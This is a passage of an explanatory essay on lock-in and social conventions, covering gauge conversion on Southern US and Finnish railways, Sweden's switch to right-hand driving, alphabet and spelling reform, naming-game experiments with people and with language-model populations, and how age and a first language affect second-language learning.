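| First railway converts | First −$20, second $0 | First +$130, second +$30 |

If the first railway converts alone, it saves $100 on its local traffic, but its other traffic still meets a break, now at the far end of its line. If the second converts alone, its traffic has to cross two breaks instead of one. Both railways gain by converting together, but not by going first. This is a coordination problem, which the companies could solve at the cartel's meetings.

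The cartel also controlled prices. It had formed in 1875 after price wars, and it gave each carrier a fixed share of the traffic on each route. Members had to deposit 20% of their revenue, which the cartel used to compensate any carrier that fell short of its share. It posted agents at stations, audited the books and refused through traffic to railways that would not join. Gross argues that without such control, rival routes that had all converted would have undercut each other until customers received the whole saving, and the companies could not have recovered the cost of converting.

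That argument shows why competing railways might not all convert, but one route could still have converted alone to undercut the others. Railways in other regions had abandoned their 4-foot-10, 5-foot-6 and 6-foot gauges without this cartel. Gross accepts that the South might have converted anyway, though perhaps later and more gradually. The cartel is a good explanation for how so many companies could convert on the same two days, but it probably wasn't the only way to change gauge.

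### Who gained

Gross used the cartel's detailed traffic records to study merchandise sent from four northern ports to 13 southern cities, or 52 routes in all. The records cover three financial years before the conversion and four after it. Freight could travel by rail all the way, or by steamship to a southern port and then inland by rail. Freight that came by sea avoided the breaks of gauge, so Gross compared rail with steamship traffic before and after the change. He also compared short routes with long ones. Exchanging bogies cost the same whatever the distance, so it made up a larger part of the cost of a short trip, and the conversion should have mattered more on short routes.

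The effect weakened with distance. On the shortest quarter of routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56%, while on the longest quarter it fell from 23% to 19%, a change that could be due to chance. Gross's estimates imply about 50% more rail freight and 30% less steamship freight on a 500-mile route, with the effect disappearing at 700 to 750 miles. Steamships are an imperfect comparison because freight that moved to rail counts twice, once as a gain for the railways and once as a loss for the ships. Gross therefore also modelled each side's market share directly and found the same pattern.

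Total shipments on short routes grew no faster than on long ones. An equal rise on all the routes would not show up in this comparison, and four years may have been too short for new trade to develop, as Gross says. The evidence on prices is more direct. Gross found the cartel's rates for 13 classes of freight on 36 of the routes. Between March 1886 and July 1887, the only changes were small increases on two routes from Philadelphia.

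The model may explain why prices would not change. With the simple demand curve Gross uses, a cartel passes on half of any cut in its average costs. If railways and steamships start with equal traffic and only the railways' costs fall, the cartel's best cut in the common price is a quarter of the railways' saving per ton. The members quarrelled over every change in rates and needed a unanimous vote, so such a small cut may not have been worth negotiating.

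The railways therefore seem to have kept most of the money. On 29 May, when a leading financial paper explained the coming change, shares in the Louisville & Nashville rose 4 percentage points more than the market would predict. By the end of June the difference was 17 points. Shares in the Richmond & Danville, which also crossed the border, did similarly well. Railways in the interior had to convert for the plan to work, but their shares saw no comparable rise. This evidence is thin because it covers only two companies over two months, though it fits the traffic figures. Steamship companies lost business, while shippers who switched gained a faster service for the same price. Ending a lock-in can thus create savings without lowering prices if the companies that organize the change also control what they charge.

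Outdated equipment can be harder to replace when the gains are harder to share. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons, many of them owned by the mines, until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Scott that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and the law made them either carry those wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalized both industries. This may be a case of remediable inefficiency, the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted anyone had documented. Confirming this would require knowing the cost of changing the law earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

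### Finland's second gauge

Finland still uses a gauge of 1,524 mm, exactly 5 feet, which the American South gave up, so freight and passengers have to change trains at its northern land border with Sweden. The Finnish government now wants to extend the European gauge from the Swedish border town of Haparanda to Kemi, and later to Oulu and Rovaniemi, in a project called Rail Nordica.

In September 2026 the government proposed raising the limit on planning money from just over €60 million to €107 million, so that planning could include the lines to Oulu and Rovaniemi. Reunanen (2026), in the Finnish news report *Hallitus esitti kymmeniä miljoonia lisää rahaa yhdelle pohjoisen raidehankkeelle*, quotes the transport minister, Lulu Ranne, as saying that the EU might pay 50% of the cost if everything went well, but the EU has not agreed to this. Lapin Kansa's editorial *Pohjoisen ratahanke etenee,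 mutta kiskotien rakentaminen ei ole vieläkään varmaa* (2026) notes that Finland can apply for EU construction money next year but that it is not yet certain the line will be built.

Planning of the first section should continue until 2029, according to High North News' *Plans of Seamless Railway Connections from Northern Finland to Northern Norway*. In 2025 Ranne expected work to start at the beginning of the 2030s, High North News reported. In September 2026 she told reporters that most of the construction might begin in the late 2030s, if the state secures the funding.

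The main reasons are military. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, and the Norwegian port of Narvik is one of the main places where allied reinforcements would land. In a 2024 exercise, American forces moved large amounts of equipment from Narvik through Sweden to Finland by rail and road. Ranne says that big NATO exercises in Lapland have shown that the border is a bottleneck, and that a through line would help to evacuate people. It would also give Finland another supply route if war or a crisis disrupted shipping in the Baltic. EU rules also require member states with a different gauge to study, plan and promote the European one.

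The commercial case looks weaker. Haapalahti (2026), in *Pohjoisen ratasuunnitelmat vaativat rohkeita päätöksiä*, an opinion piece that supports new northern links, concedes that studies have not found the several million tonnes of new freight a year needed to justify spending billions. Passenger trains across the border resumed in August 2026, and two months later Järnvägar.nu's *Stort intresse men få resenärer* (2026) reported plenty of interest but few travellers. Such early passenger numbers are little evidence of freight demand and no evidence of the line's value in a war.

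The Southern railways converted their existing track, but engineers in Finland have planned mostly new European-gauge track beside the old. Converting only the northern tracks would cut them off from the rest of the Finnish network and move the break of gauge from the border to Oulu. A technical study, *Övergång till europeisk spårvidd i norra Finland, teknisk utredning*, puts the cost for the whole network north of Oulu, with a branch to Raahe, at about €3.2 billion. The cost per kilometre is €2.8 million where the new track fits on the existing embankment and €12.3 million where it needs its own foundations on soft ground. Southern companies could convert cheaply because they only had to move a rail and adjust their wheels, whereas Finland would be building a second railway. Freight from Sweden to Helsinki would still have to change gauge at Oulu.

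### Living with two gauges

One alternative is dual-gauge track, which carries trains of both gauges. When the gauges are far enough apart, three rails are enough, one of them shared. The Finnish and European gauges differ by only 89 mm, less than the width of a rail's base, so they need four. Haapalahti wants Finland to try this. The technical study estimates €2.0 million a kilometre, less than any new parallel track, but it found problems with using four rails over long distances. The two kinds of train run along slightly different centre lines, which makes it hard to hang one electric wire above both. Four-rail track is also harder to maintain, and building it would disrupt lines that have no alternative route. The study therefore proposes it mainly for short stretches in town centres and station yards.

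The other remedies change the train. Some wagons have wheels that slide along their axles to fit either gauge. Heavy freight can go through a transfer yard, where workers exchange the bogies or move the containers to another train. Haapalahti points out that Finland would need such equipment before any European-gauge line could open. These remedies can therefore help a conversion by keeping traffic moving while both gauges are in use.

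Devices such as hoists can also delay conversion to a common gauge, because the less each break of gauge costs, the less there is to gain by removing it. Suppose that better hoists cut the cost of each break in the two-railway example from $1 a ton to 70 cents. Converting together would still save $280 for an outlay of $240. But the second railway's share of the saving would fall to $105, less than the $120 it has to spend, so it would refuse unless the first railway paid it to take part. At 50 cents a ton, the total saving would be $200, less than the outlay, so keeping both gauges would be the better choice.

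Something similar may have happened in the South, which relied on hoists for years before it converted its gauge, although Gross did not test whether the hoists delayed the conversion. The total cost of using them grew with trade. By the 1880s every important crossing point on the region's border had a hoist and acres of spare bogies. Ranne rejects a permanent arrangement of this kind for Finland because she thinks troops and equipment would lose too much time at the border.

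## Driving sides, spelling and other conventions

Drivers keep to their country's side of the road mainly because each expects the others to do so. They could switch sides with little new equipment or practice, whereas railways had to move their rails to change gauge and typists had to retrain to change keyboards.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built a general theory on this kind of expectation. One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade local telephone calls cut out after three minutes. If both people rang back, each found the line busy, and if neither did, the conversation was over. Residents soon settled on the rule that the original caller rings back. Having the older person ring back would have worked almost as well if enough people had started with that rule.

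Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how people deal with a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as nearly everyone else does. There must also be at least one alternative that people would follow just as willingly if the others did. All this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A convention doesn't require an agreement. People remember what worked last time and expect others to remember it too, and by repeating it they add another precedent.

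The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) collects objections to Lewis's account, and two of them matter for lock-in. Tyler Burge argued that an isolated people who believed theirs was the only possible language would still speak it by convention. Such people would be very unlikely to organize a change. Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions also set what people ought to do, which Lewis's definition leaves out. Lewis had anticipated this kind of objection in his book, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because people disapprove of anyone who frustrates their expectations. Gilbert answered that a tendency is not enough, since on his definition a convention could exist without any such disapproval. Where there is disapproval, it can make a convention harder to leave than coordination alone would.

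Some habits also persist even when people have little need to coordinate. American social security originally encouraged people to retire at 65. In the early 1960s a new law made expected benefits much the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, yet the spike in retirements at 65 lasted well into the 1990s. H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015) traces the number to the German pension system of the 1880s, which other countries copied. People seem to have used 65 as a ready-made answer to the difficult question of when to retire, long after the reason for it had gone.

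### How many have to move

Two drivers meet on a narrow road. They each get 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they don't, with your payoff first:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a share p of oncoming drivers keep right, and that passing one safely is worth 1 to you and colliding is worth 0. Keeping right is then worth p on average and keeping left is worth 1 − p, so keeping right is better when p is above 50%. If passing safely on the right is instead worth 1.5, perhaps because most cars have their steering wheels on the left, keeping right is worth 1.5p on average. That is more than 1 − p when p is above 1/2.5, or 40%.

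In general, a new convention worth v times the old one needs a share of 1/(1 + v) of the population before it attracts anyone else. It must be three times as good for a quarter of the population to be enough, and nine times as good for a tenth. Below the threshold, anyone who switches is worse off. Drivers can't change sides a few at a time, because those who switched would also risk killing someone.

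Which side of the road people drive on depends more on what they expect other drivers to do than on the police. Lewis points out that he would drive on the left if he expected everyone else to, even if the highway patrol might punish him for it.

### Change by accident

A convention can change even when the people who depart from it aren't trying to change it. In *Social Norms*, Young (2007) describes a population whose members meet in random pairs. In each period, some people repeat their previous choice, most of the others choose whatever would do best against the previous period's choices, and a few choose at random. The random choices usually have no lasting effect, but occasionally enough people happen to deviate together to pass the threshold, and everyone else then does better by following them.

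In a simple model, 12 people choose between an old convention and a new one worth 1.5 times as much. Each person has a one in ten chance of doing the opposite of their best choice in any period, and for simplicity nobody repeats a choice out of habit. Switching the group from the old convention to the new takes five simultaneous deviations, which happens about once in 230 periods. Switching it back takes eight, which happens about once in 290,000 periods. In the long run, the group spends over 99.9% of its time with the better convention.

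In a large group, however, the long run can be very long. With 100 people and the same odds, the 41 deviations needed would coincide less than once in a trillion periods. Chance might change a convention in a village or a small profession, and the change might then spread to neighbouring groups, but chance won't change a whole country's convention at once.

Chance does not always favour the better convention. In Young's example, traders choose between two kinds of money that can also be worn as ornaments. Coins are worth 5 to each trader when both use them, plus 1 as an ornament whatever the other trader does, while shells are worth 2 in trade and 3 as an ornament. Everyone would be better off with coins, which give 6 in total against 5 for shells. But if a share p of traders use coins, a coin is worth 5p + 1 and a shell 2(1 − p) + 3, so coins are the better choice only when p is above 4/7.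 It therefore takes 57% of traders to switch the group from shells to coins and only 43% to switch it back. In the long run shells win because they are the safer choice, which economists call risk-dominant, for someone who doesn't know what others will do.

The same reasoning applies to groups with opposed interests. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, considered three rules for a married couple's property: the husband owns it, the wife owns it, or they own it jointly. A sole owner gets a payoff of 5 and the other spouse 1, joint owners get 3 each, and couples who can't agree get nothing. If husbands normally own everything, a woman does better to hold out for sole ownership once more than one man in six would accept it. Joint ownership gives way only when more than three in eight of one sex would give up their share. The one-sided rules are easier to dislodge because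 one spouse gets so little under them, so joint ownership is the most durable rule in the model.

Young warns against taking this example too literally, with some reason, since British husbands controlled their wives' property for centuries. Perhaps too few women were able to hold out, or the law punished those who tried, and the model includes neither possibility.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, while its land neighbours, Norway and Finland, drove on the right. Over 90% of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which gave them a poor view of oncoming traffic when they overtook. But in a referendum on 16 October 1955, 83% voted to stay on the left and 15.5% to change. The vote was not binding, and in May 1963 parliament decided to change anyway.

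Delay had made the switch to driving on the right much more expensive. The Swedish parliament, the Riksdag (1961), noted in a review that traffic experts had urged an immediate change in the 1930s, partly because it would cost more later. An estimate for 1943 was about 16 million kronor. The Swedish government's *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition till riksdagen angående övergång till högertrafik* (1963) put the cost at around 400 million, and by 1967 the estimate had passed 600 million, or about $120 million. Inflation explains only part of the rise. Sweden had also acquired far more cars, buses and road signs, and the cost of switching grew with them, much as the cost of converting a railway grows with the length of its track.

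A special vehicle tax was to raise about 400 million kronor between 1964 and 1967. The rates ran from 20 kronor a year for a motorcycle to 100 for a lorry or bus (Riksdag, 1966). Slightly more than half of the total went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles, about 40% on streets and traffic controls, and only about 5% on information and training. Buses needed doors on the other side, and most tram lines in Stockholm closed. Drivers needed little retraining, and experiments even suggested that practising on the right before the change could do more harm than good.

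Workers put up new traffic lights and painted new road markings, covering the lights with black plastic and the markings with black tape. They also had to remove or replace about 350,000 signs. On Sunday 3 September 1967, the authorities kept all non-essential traffic off the roads from 1:00 a.m. Any vehicle still out had to stop at 4:50, cross carefully to the right, and wait until 5:00 before driving on. Larger cities closed their roads for longer.

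A law and a publicity campaign could switch Sweden to driving on the right because they changed what drivers expected of each other. Swedes knew the date and knew that other Swedes knew it, so nobody had to go first. Halting traffic during the change also avoided a dangerous period in which some drivers kept left and others kept right. Okinawa switched from right to left on 30 July 1978, to match the rest of Japan.

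Sweden recorded 157 minor accidents on the day it switched to driving on the right, 32 of which caused injuries. The following Monday there were 125 accidents, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Insurance claims fell by about 40% but returned to normal over the next six weeks, and accident rates were back at their old level by 1969. The most likely explanation is that nervous drivers took more care for a while. Better visibility when overtaking may also have had a lasting benefit, but that effect can't be isolated in national totals.

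It is hard to say whether the old rule was a remediable inefficiency. The planners judged that the benefits exceeded the cost. Accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden had been rising faster than border crossings. But many of the benefits went to people who drove across the border or would learn to drive later, while every vehicle owner paid the tax. Voters could reasonably have judged the change a bad bargain for themselves.

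### Old spellings and a new alphabet

English spelling was standardized while pronunciation was still changing. William Caxton brought printing to England in 1476, during a shift in English vowels that lasted from about 1400 to 1700. By around 1650 printers had largely settled on one spelling for most words, but pronunciation kept changing. Many of today's silent letters reflect medieval speech, such as the *k* and *gh* in "knight", which Chaucer's contemporaries pronounced. The different spellings of "meet" and "meat" reflect vowels that once differed.

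Mixed spellings are much less dangerous than mixed driving sides. Readers who expect "colour" can easily understand "color", so reformers don't need everyone to change on the same day. In the early nineteenth century, Noah Webster's books helped establish "color" and "center" in the United States, but his "tung" and "wimmen" did not catch on. In 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt ordered the government's printers to use 300 simplified spellings, including "thru", but gave up within months when Congress objected.

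Small spelling reforms fail partly because readers disapprove of the new spellings, even though they can read them. Young observes that breaches of etiquette can damage a person's reputation because others take them as a sign of unreliability in more important things. Similarly, a job applicant who writes "nite" loses a little credibility and gains almost nothing. Reform would also be less of an improvement than it first appears, because people with different accents would want different spellings, and "sign" would lose its visible link with "signature". Still, the present system makes learning to read English slower for children than learning to read Finnish or Italian.

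Turkey changed its alphabet within a few months. The Arabic script marked the eight vowels of Turkish poorly, and on 1 November 1928 parliament adopted a Latin alphabet designed for the language. Newspapers had to use it from 1 December and new books from the start of 1929. Only about one in ten of the country's roughly 13.6 million people could read at the time. The government opened special schools for adults, and literacy had roughly doubled by 1935. The expansion of schooling could account for much of that increase, so it does not reliably show how much easier the new letters were.

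### Does the number of readers decide it?

Turkey's change of script suggests that a writing system is easy to replace when few people have learned it. In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, relearning takes each reader 100 hours, and the new script saves each beginner 50. If one million people can already read, they spend 100 million hours relearning, while the other nine million save 450 million. If nine million can already read, relearning takes 900 million hours and the other million save only 50 million. With 200,000 new pupils a year, the country would need another 85 years to make up the remaining 850 million hours.

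How hard a convention is to change depends on how much time each user needs to adjust, as well as on the number of users. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, nearly every adult used the roads, yet they adjusted within weeks because they only had to adapt a skill they already had. A new alphabet also cuts later generations off from older writing, however few people could read when it was introduced. Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet in 1928, and most Turks today can't read their great-grandparents' letters or gravestones.

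The number of trained users is a much poorer guide to whether a change will happen. Most people in Iran, as in Turkey, could not read in 1928, yet Iran kept the Arabic script. Many people in England also could not read while printers were settling the spelling, but nobody had both the power and the wish to impose a different one. Azerbaijan replaced Cyrillic with a Latin alphabet between 1991 and 2001, although almost everyone could read Cyrillic. The country had just left the Soviet Union, and its government wanted the break to be visible. Low literacy made Turkey's reform easier, but the reform also required a one-party government determined to turn the country towards Europe.

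### Names in the laboratory

Historical changes can rarely be repeated, so researchers have had small groups invent conventions under controlled conditions. Young describes one such experiment, published by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in 2015. They showed pairs of people a photograph of a face and gave each person 20 seconds to suggest a name for it. The players received a reward if their names matched and a small penalty if they didn't. Groups of 24 to 96 people played 25 rounds with changing partners, and each person knew only the names that their own partners had given.

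The outcome depended on who could meet whom. In a typical group where anyone could meet anyone, one name dominated by round 10 and had displaced all others by round 24. In a typical group where each person met only their four nearest neighbours on a ring, five local names had formed by round 10, with contested borders between them. The regional gauges of early American railways similarly spread between neighbours until they reached a different gauge.

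In 2018, Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues tested how such a convention could be overturned. In groups of 20 to 30 people that had already settled on a name, they planted a minority who always gave a different one. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), very few people changed when the minority was below 25% of the group. At 25% or above, uptake of the new name reached 72%.

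### How a quarter can beat a half

Neither name in that experiment was better than the other, so the simple threshold was one half. A quarter of the group can still succeed because people see only which names their recent partners used, not how common each name is in the whole group. Some people happen to meet several committed members in a row and switch. Others then meet these people as well as the committed members, who never switch, however often they fail to match.

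A small calculation shows how this builds up. Suppose that each uncommitted person uses whichever name was more common among their last five partners, and everyone meets five new partners between steps. The share of the whole group that uses the new name then changes as follows:

| Committed minority | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 40% | 49% | 61% | 78% |
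| 15% | 15% | 17% | 18% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

With a 25% minority, about one uncommitted person in ten meets at least three users of the new name at the first step, and soon nearly everyone has switched. With a 15% minority, too few people switch to persuade the rest, and the new name stalls at about 20%. Under these assumptions, the threshold is between 16 and 17%.

Longer memories make it harder for a minority to change a convention, because a few unusual encounters count for less. In a simulation of 10,000 agents who each remembered 25 encounters, *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) found that a minority of 30.8% failed and one of 31% succeeded. If memory were unlimited, everyone would know the true share of people following each convention, and the threshold would return to one half.

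The 25% figure therefore depends on the setting. Centola and his colleagues had predicted it from a model fitted to their own experiment, including its group sizes and number of rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives a usual range of 20 to 30%, which varies with people's memories and how closely their contacts are connected. The participants also had nothing invested in the old name, unlike Swedish drivers, a quarter of whom could not have changed the country's driving side by persistently driving on the right.

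### Groups of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, played the naming game with groups of language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Typically, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each copy chose one of ten letters. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Each copy had a record of its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. Of the four models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, three produced groups that agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups using the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies also agreed.

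Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when a single copy of the model had no measurable preference. Choosing between Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round, indistinguishable from chance, but 56% of the time by the third. The difference came from how they responded after failing with both letters. A copy that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45%. More M's in one round led to more successes with M in the next, and most groups settled on M.

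This bias also affected how easily a committed minority could overturn a convention. In one Llama 3 group, replacing the weaker letter took only 2% committed agents, or one agent in a group of 48. In a Llama 2 group, overturning the stronger letter took a committed majority of 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. Their starting point made no lasting difference, so they showed neither lock-in nor path dependence. As with Young's shells, one convention was easier to reach and harder to leave, but here neither had the higher payoff.

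These results are for four models that newer ones have since replaced, and the thresholds differed so much between them that none is a good guide to other systems. They are also not a good guide to people, who may not have the same biases when choosing between arbitrary names.

In Mohan and Biro's (2026) *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, pairs of people played a game in which both players had to choose the same colour. The pairs developed arbitrary rankings of the colours and kept using them even when they could see each other's screens and might have followed a simpler strategy. When an experienced player then joined a beginner, the new pair formed a convention faster than pairs of beginners had, but it was not the experienced player's earlier ranking.

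## How a first language affects learning a second

A language is a set of conventions in Lewis's sense, because people speak it to be understood by others who do the same. Someone who moves abroad faces no coordination problem, since they have good reason to adopt the local language and don't need anyone else to change. Yet people who start learning a language as adults often keep a foreign accent and continue to make obvious grammatical mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much of this difficulty comes from age and how much from already knowing another language.

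### Sounds that merge

Hindi speakers distinguish two consonants that sound like *t* to English speakers. They make one with the tongue against the teeth and the other with the tongue curled back. The psychologists Janet Werker and Richard Tees tested whether babies from English-speaking homes could hear the difference. According to *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing*, babies of six to eight months did as well as adult Hindi speakers, while babies of 10 to 12 months failed. This loss, which psychologists call perceptual narrowing, happens at around six months for vowels and 10 to 12 months for consonants, according to *Perceptual Narrowing in Speech and Face Recognition*.

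Over the same months, babies get better at the contrasts they hear around them. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues tested American and Japanese babies on *la* and *ra*, which Japanese speakers hear as the same syllable. According to *An exploratory fNIRS study on directional asymmetry in segmental discrimination*, the American babies did considerably better at 10 to 12 months than at six to eight months, but the Japanese babies found the contrast very hard at both ages. Both groups also found a change from *ra* to *la* harder to notice than the reverse, so some of the difficulty doesn't come from the language they were learning.

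Babies who fail a test of distinguishing foreign speech sounds may not have lost the ability permanently. In *Perceptual Reorganization of Lexical Tones*, German babies could distinguish tones, the pitch patterns that separate words in languages such as Mandarin, at six months. They did worse at nine months but recovered by 18 months, and the decline appeared with only one of the two test methods.

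Narrowing helps listeners recognise words, because the same consonant varies from one speaker to the next and it helps to ignore variation that never changes a word. Suppose listeners hear every sound as halfway between the sound that reached their ears and the centre of the nearest category they know. If English *r* is centred at 40 and *l* at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, an English listener hears sounds at 45 and 55 as 42.5 and 57.5, so the gap between them grows from 10 to 15. Japanese has a single category. If it is centred at 50, a Japanese listener hears the same two sounds as 47.5 and 52.5, and the gap shrinks to 5.

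Babies whose perception of speech doesn't narrow to the sounds of their own language on time may be at a disadvantage. *Atypical perceptual narrowing in prematurely born infants* reports that healthy Finnish babies had narrowed by age one, as measured by their responses to an Estonian vowel. Very premature babies had not, and this was associated with slower language learning by age two. A more general problem with processing sound could explain both.

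Adults can partly recover the ability to hear a contrast between sounds that they had lost. *The impact of poverty on the development of brain networks* describes an experiment in which Japanese adults practised telling *r* from *l*. Some started with easy examples that became harder as they improved, while others heard difficult examples throughout. Within each group, only some were told after each answer whether they were right. Tests after three and six sessions showed clear learning in every condition except difficult examples without feedback.

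Ordinary conversation resembles the condition that failed, because speakers don't exaggerate the difference between "right" and "light" or tell listeners which word they just heard. If both words sound the same to a learner, each new example may only strengthen the single category. This would be a form of lock-in in which the learner's existing categories limit what they learn from new examples. A few hours of suitable practice can at least weaken it, but learners who clearly improve are still far from hearing the contrast as native speakers do.

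### When grammar gets harder

In the best-known study of age and grammar, published in 1989, Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport tested people who had moved to the United States at different ages. The correlation between age of arrival and score was −0.87 among those who arrived before 16, close to a perfect negative correlation of −1, and −0.16 among those who arrived later. This looked like evidence of a critical period, a stretch of life in which people learn something best, which faded through childhood and ended by about puberty.

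But Johnson and Newport measured how well people ended up speaking, which is different from how fast they could learn at a given age. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, explain why the two come apart. They assume that a learner's knowledge approaches full mastery more and more slowly, according to the formula

knowledge = 1 − e^(−L),

where L adds up, year by year, the learning rate multiplied by the amount of exposure. Suppose that exposure is constant and the rate is 0.2 a year until the age of 17 and 0.1 after that. The share of the grammar that people know would then be as follows:

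| Age at first exposure | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 97.5% |
| 15 | 70% | 95.9% |
| 20 | 63% | 95.0% |

After 10 years of learning, anyone who started after age seven is behind those who started earlier, although nobody's ability to learn changed before 17. Someone who compared only these results might think the ability begins to decline at seven.

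To estimate the learning rate, Hartshorne and his colleagues needed people who varied in age, the age they started learning English, and experience with the language. They put a grammar quiz online that guessed each person's native language and English dialect, and people shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook. The researchers analyzed answers from 669,498 people to 95 questions on which native speakers of 13 kinds of English mostly agreed. In the best-fitting model, the learning rate stayed constant until age 17.4 and then declined steadily. This model explained 89% of the variation in average scores, compared with 66% for a model with a constant rate throughout life.

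The quiz also showed that native speakers' grammar kept improving slightly until about age 30. Immigrants who had started English by age 10 to 12 ended up about as good at grammar as people who had spoken English and another language from birth, while those who started later did worse.

Hartshorne and colleagues also used their large sample to test how much a smaller one can show. They repeatedly drew samples of 69 people from their data, matching the size of Johnson and Newport's 1989 study. The results varied so much that both that study's pattern and the failures to repeat it could have been chance. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* (Vanhove, 2013) had already criticized the statistics used in this field. When Vanhove reanalysed two earlier datasets, the age patterns that a critical period predicts were not consistent across languages.

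### Turning 18 or leaving school

A person's current age equals the age at which they started learning a language plus the years since then. Researchers can't vary one of these while holding the other two fixed, so even with a huge sample they can separate the effects only by making assumptions about how learning accumulates. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, tested some of those assumptions. They enlarged the sample to 1.13 million people, gave more informative questions more weight, and allowed the learning rate to follow a wider range of curves. The learning rate still began to decline at about age 18, with uncertainty ranging from 17.0 to 19.4 across their four analyses.

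All four analyses fitted one curve to every type of learner. In *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, Van der Slik and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the original data with a separate curve for each type. A smooth decline fitted better for people who spoke only English, people bilingual from birth and people who moved to an English-speaking country early in life. A curve with a sudden change fitted better only for people who learned English outside English-speaking countries, with the change at age 18.6, and for later immigrants, with the change at 19.0. Van der Slik and colleagues attribute these sudden changes to schooling.

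The sharp change in grammar learning at 17 or 18 could plausibly be due to schooling, because many people stop having English lessons at about that age. Testing more quiz-takers like these can't settle the question, since most of them will also have left school at around 18. Hartshorne and his colleagues acknowledged that starting work or university might explain their result, and they suggested comparing people from one country who took different educational paths. There is strong evidence that people learn grammar less well as they get older, but much weaker evidence that the brain causes a sharp change at 17 or 18.

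Schooling also affects what counts as native ability. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* compares two groups of native English speakers, from separate studies, who took the same grammar test. The group that averaged 15.9 years of education had a normal range of 89 to 100. A more typical group, which averaged 13.7 years, had a range of 83 to 100. An immigrant who scored 85 would therefore count as native only by the second group's range.

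### Age or the first language?

If older learners struggle because the brain has become less plastic, the decline should affect everyone, whatever they have learned before. If they struggle because their first language interferes, the difficulty should depend on which language they learned first, and people who have no first language should not have it.

*First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* points out that researchers can test the effect of learning a first language late only in unusual groups, because almost every hearing child already has one. One such group is deaf children who cannot hear the speech around them and meet no signers until well into childhood. In *Rethinking the critical period for language*, Mayberry describes a steady decline in people's eventual proficiency the later they are exposed to a language, including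 a first one. Interference from an earlier language can't explain the decline in these children, who had no earlier language. But a child without a language also misses much schooling and company, so the delay may do harm in ways other than reduced plasticity.

People who learn a first language late also do much worse than people who learn a second one late. An early first language therefore seems to help later learning much more than it hinders it. Some researchers argue that only first languages have a critical period. Newport, in *Is there a critical period for L1 but not L2?*, replies that the comparison shows only that an early first language helps. Age could still make a second language harder to learn, though by less than it does for a first language.

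Children adopted from abroad who stop using their first language could provide another test. If competition from a language still in use is the main obstacle to learning a second, these children should do about equally well whatever their age on arrival. If later arrivals do worse, something else must be holding them back, although it could still be a lasting effect of the first language on how they hear and learn.

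An adult's first language affects how well they learn a second. In *Linguistic dissimilarity increases age-related decline in adult language learning*, Schepens, van Hout and van der Slik analysed the official Dutch exam results of about 56,000 immigrants who had arrived between the ages of 18 and 50. They spoke 50 first languages, which the researchers compared with Dutch in vocabulary, word structure and sounds. Scores fell with age of arrival from about 25 onwards, and the fall was steeper, especially in speaking, for people whose first language was less like Dutch. Among speakers of the most similar languages, older arrivals did only slightly worse than younger ones.

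Few schools outside the Netherlands and Belgium teach Dutch, so the age at which these people arrived is a good guide to when they started learning it. Leaving school is therefore a less likely explanation here than for English. Schepens and colleagues also accounted for education, length of residence and access to secondary schools in the country of birth. They could not measure how much Dutch each person heard or used, and the data exclude anyone who never took the exam. Still, a uniform loss of plasticity would not by itself explain why age mattered so much less for speakers of languages similar to Dutch.

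On the English quiz, by contrast, Hartshorne and his colleagues found only small and inconsistent differences between speakers of Chinese, Romance, Slavic, Uralic and West Germanic languages who had at least 30 years of experience with English. However, they had too few people to detect any but fairly large effects. The immigrants learning Dutch had been in the country for only four years on average, so a similar first language may mostly speed up learning and have less effect on the final level. Nobody has followed the same learners for long enough to check this.

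Hartshorne and his colleagues also cited the shape of their curve as evidence against interference. They reasoned that if a first language interfered more as people came to know it better, learning should slow throughout childhood, not suddenly at 17. But this argument holds only if the sudden change is real and comes from learning ability. If Van der Slik and his colleagues are right about the smooth declines and the effects of schooling, gradual interference remains possible. Hartshorne and his colleagues also accept that interference could build up unevenly.

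Both explanations are probably partly true, and they are hard to separate. Perceptual narrowing, for instance, changes what a listener can easily learn, but experience determines which contrasts it affects.

### A head start

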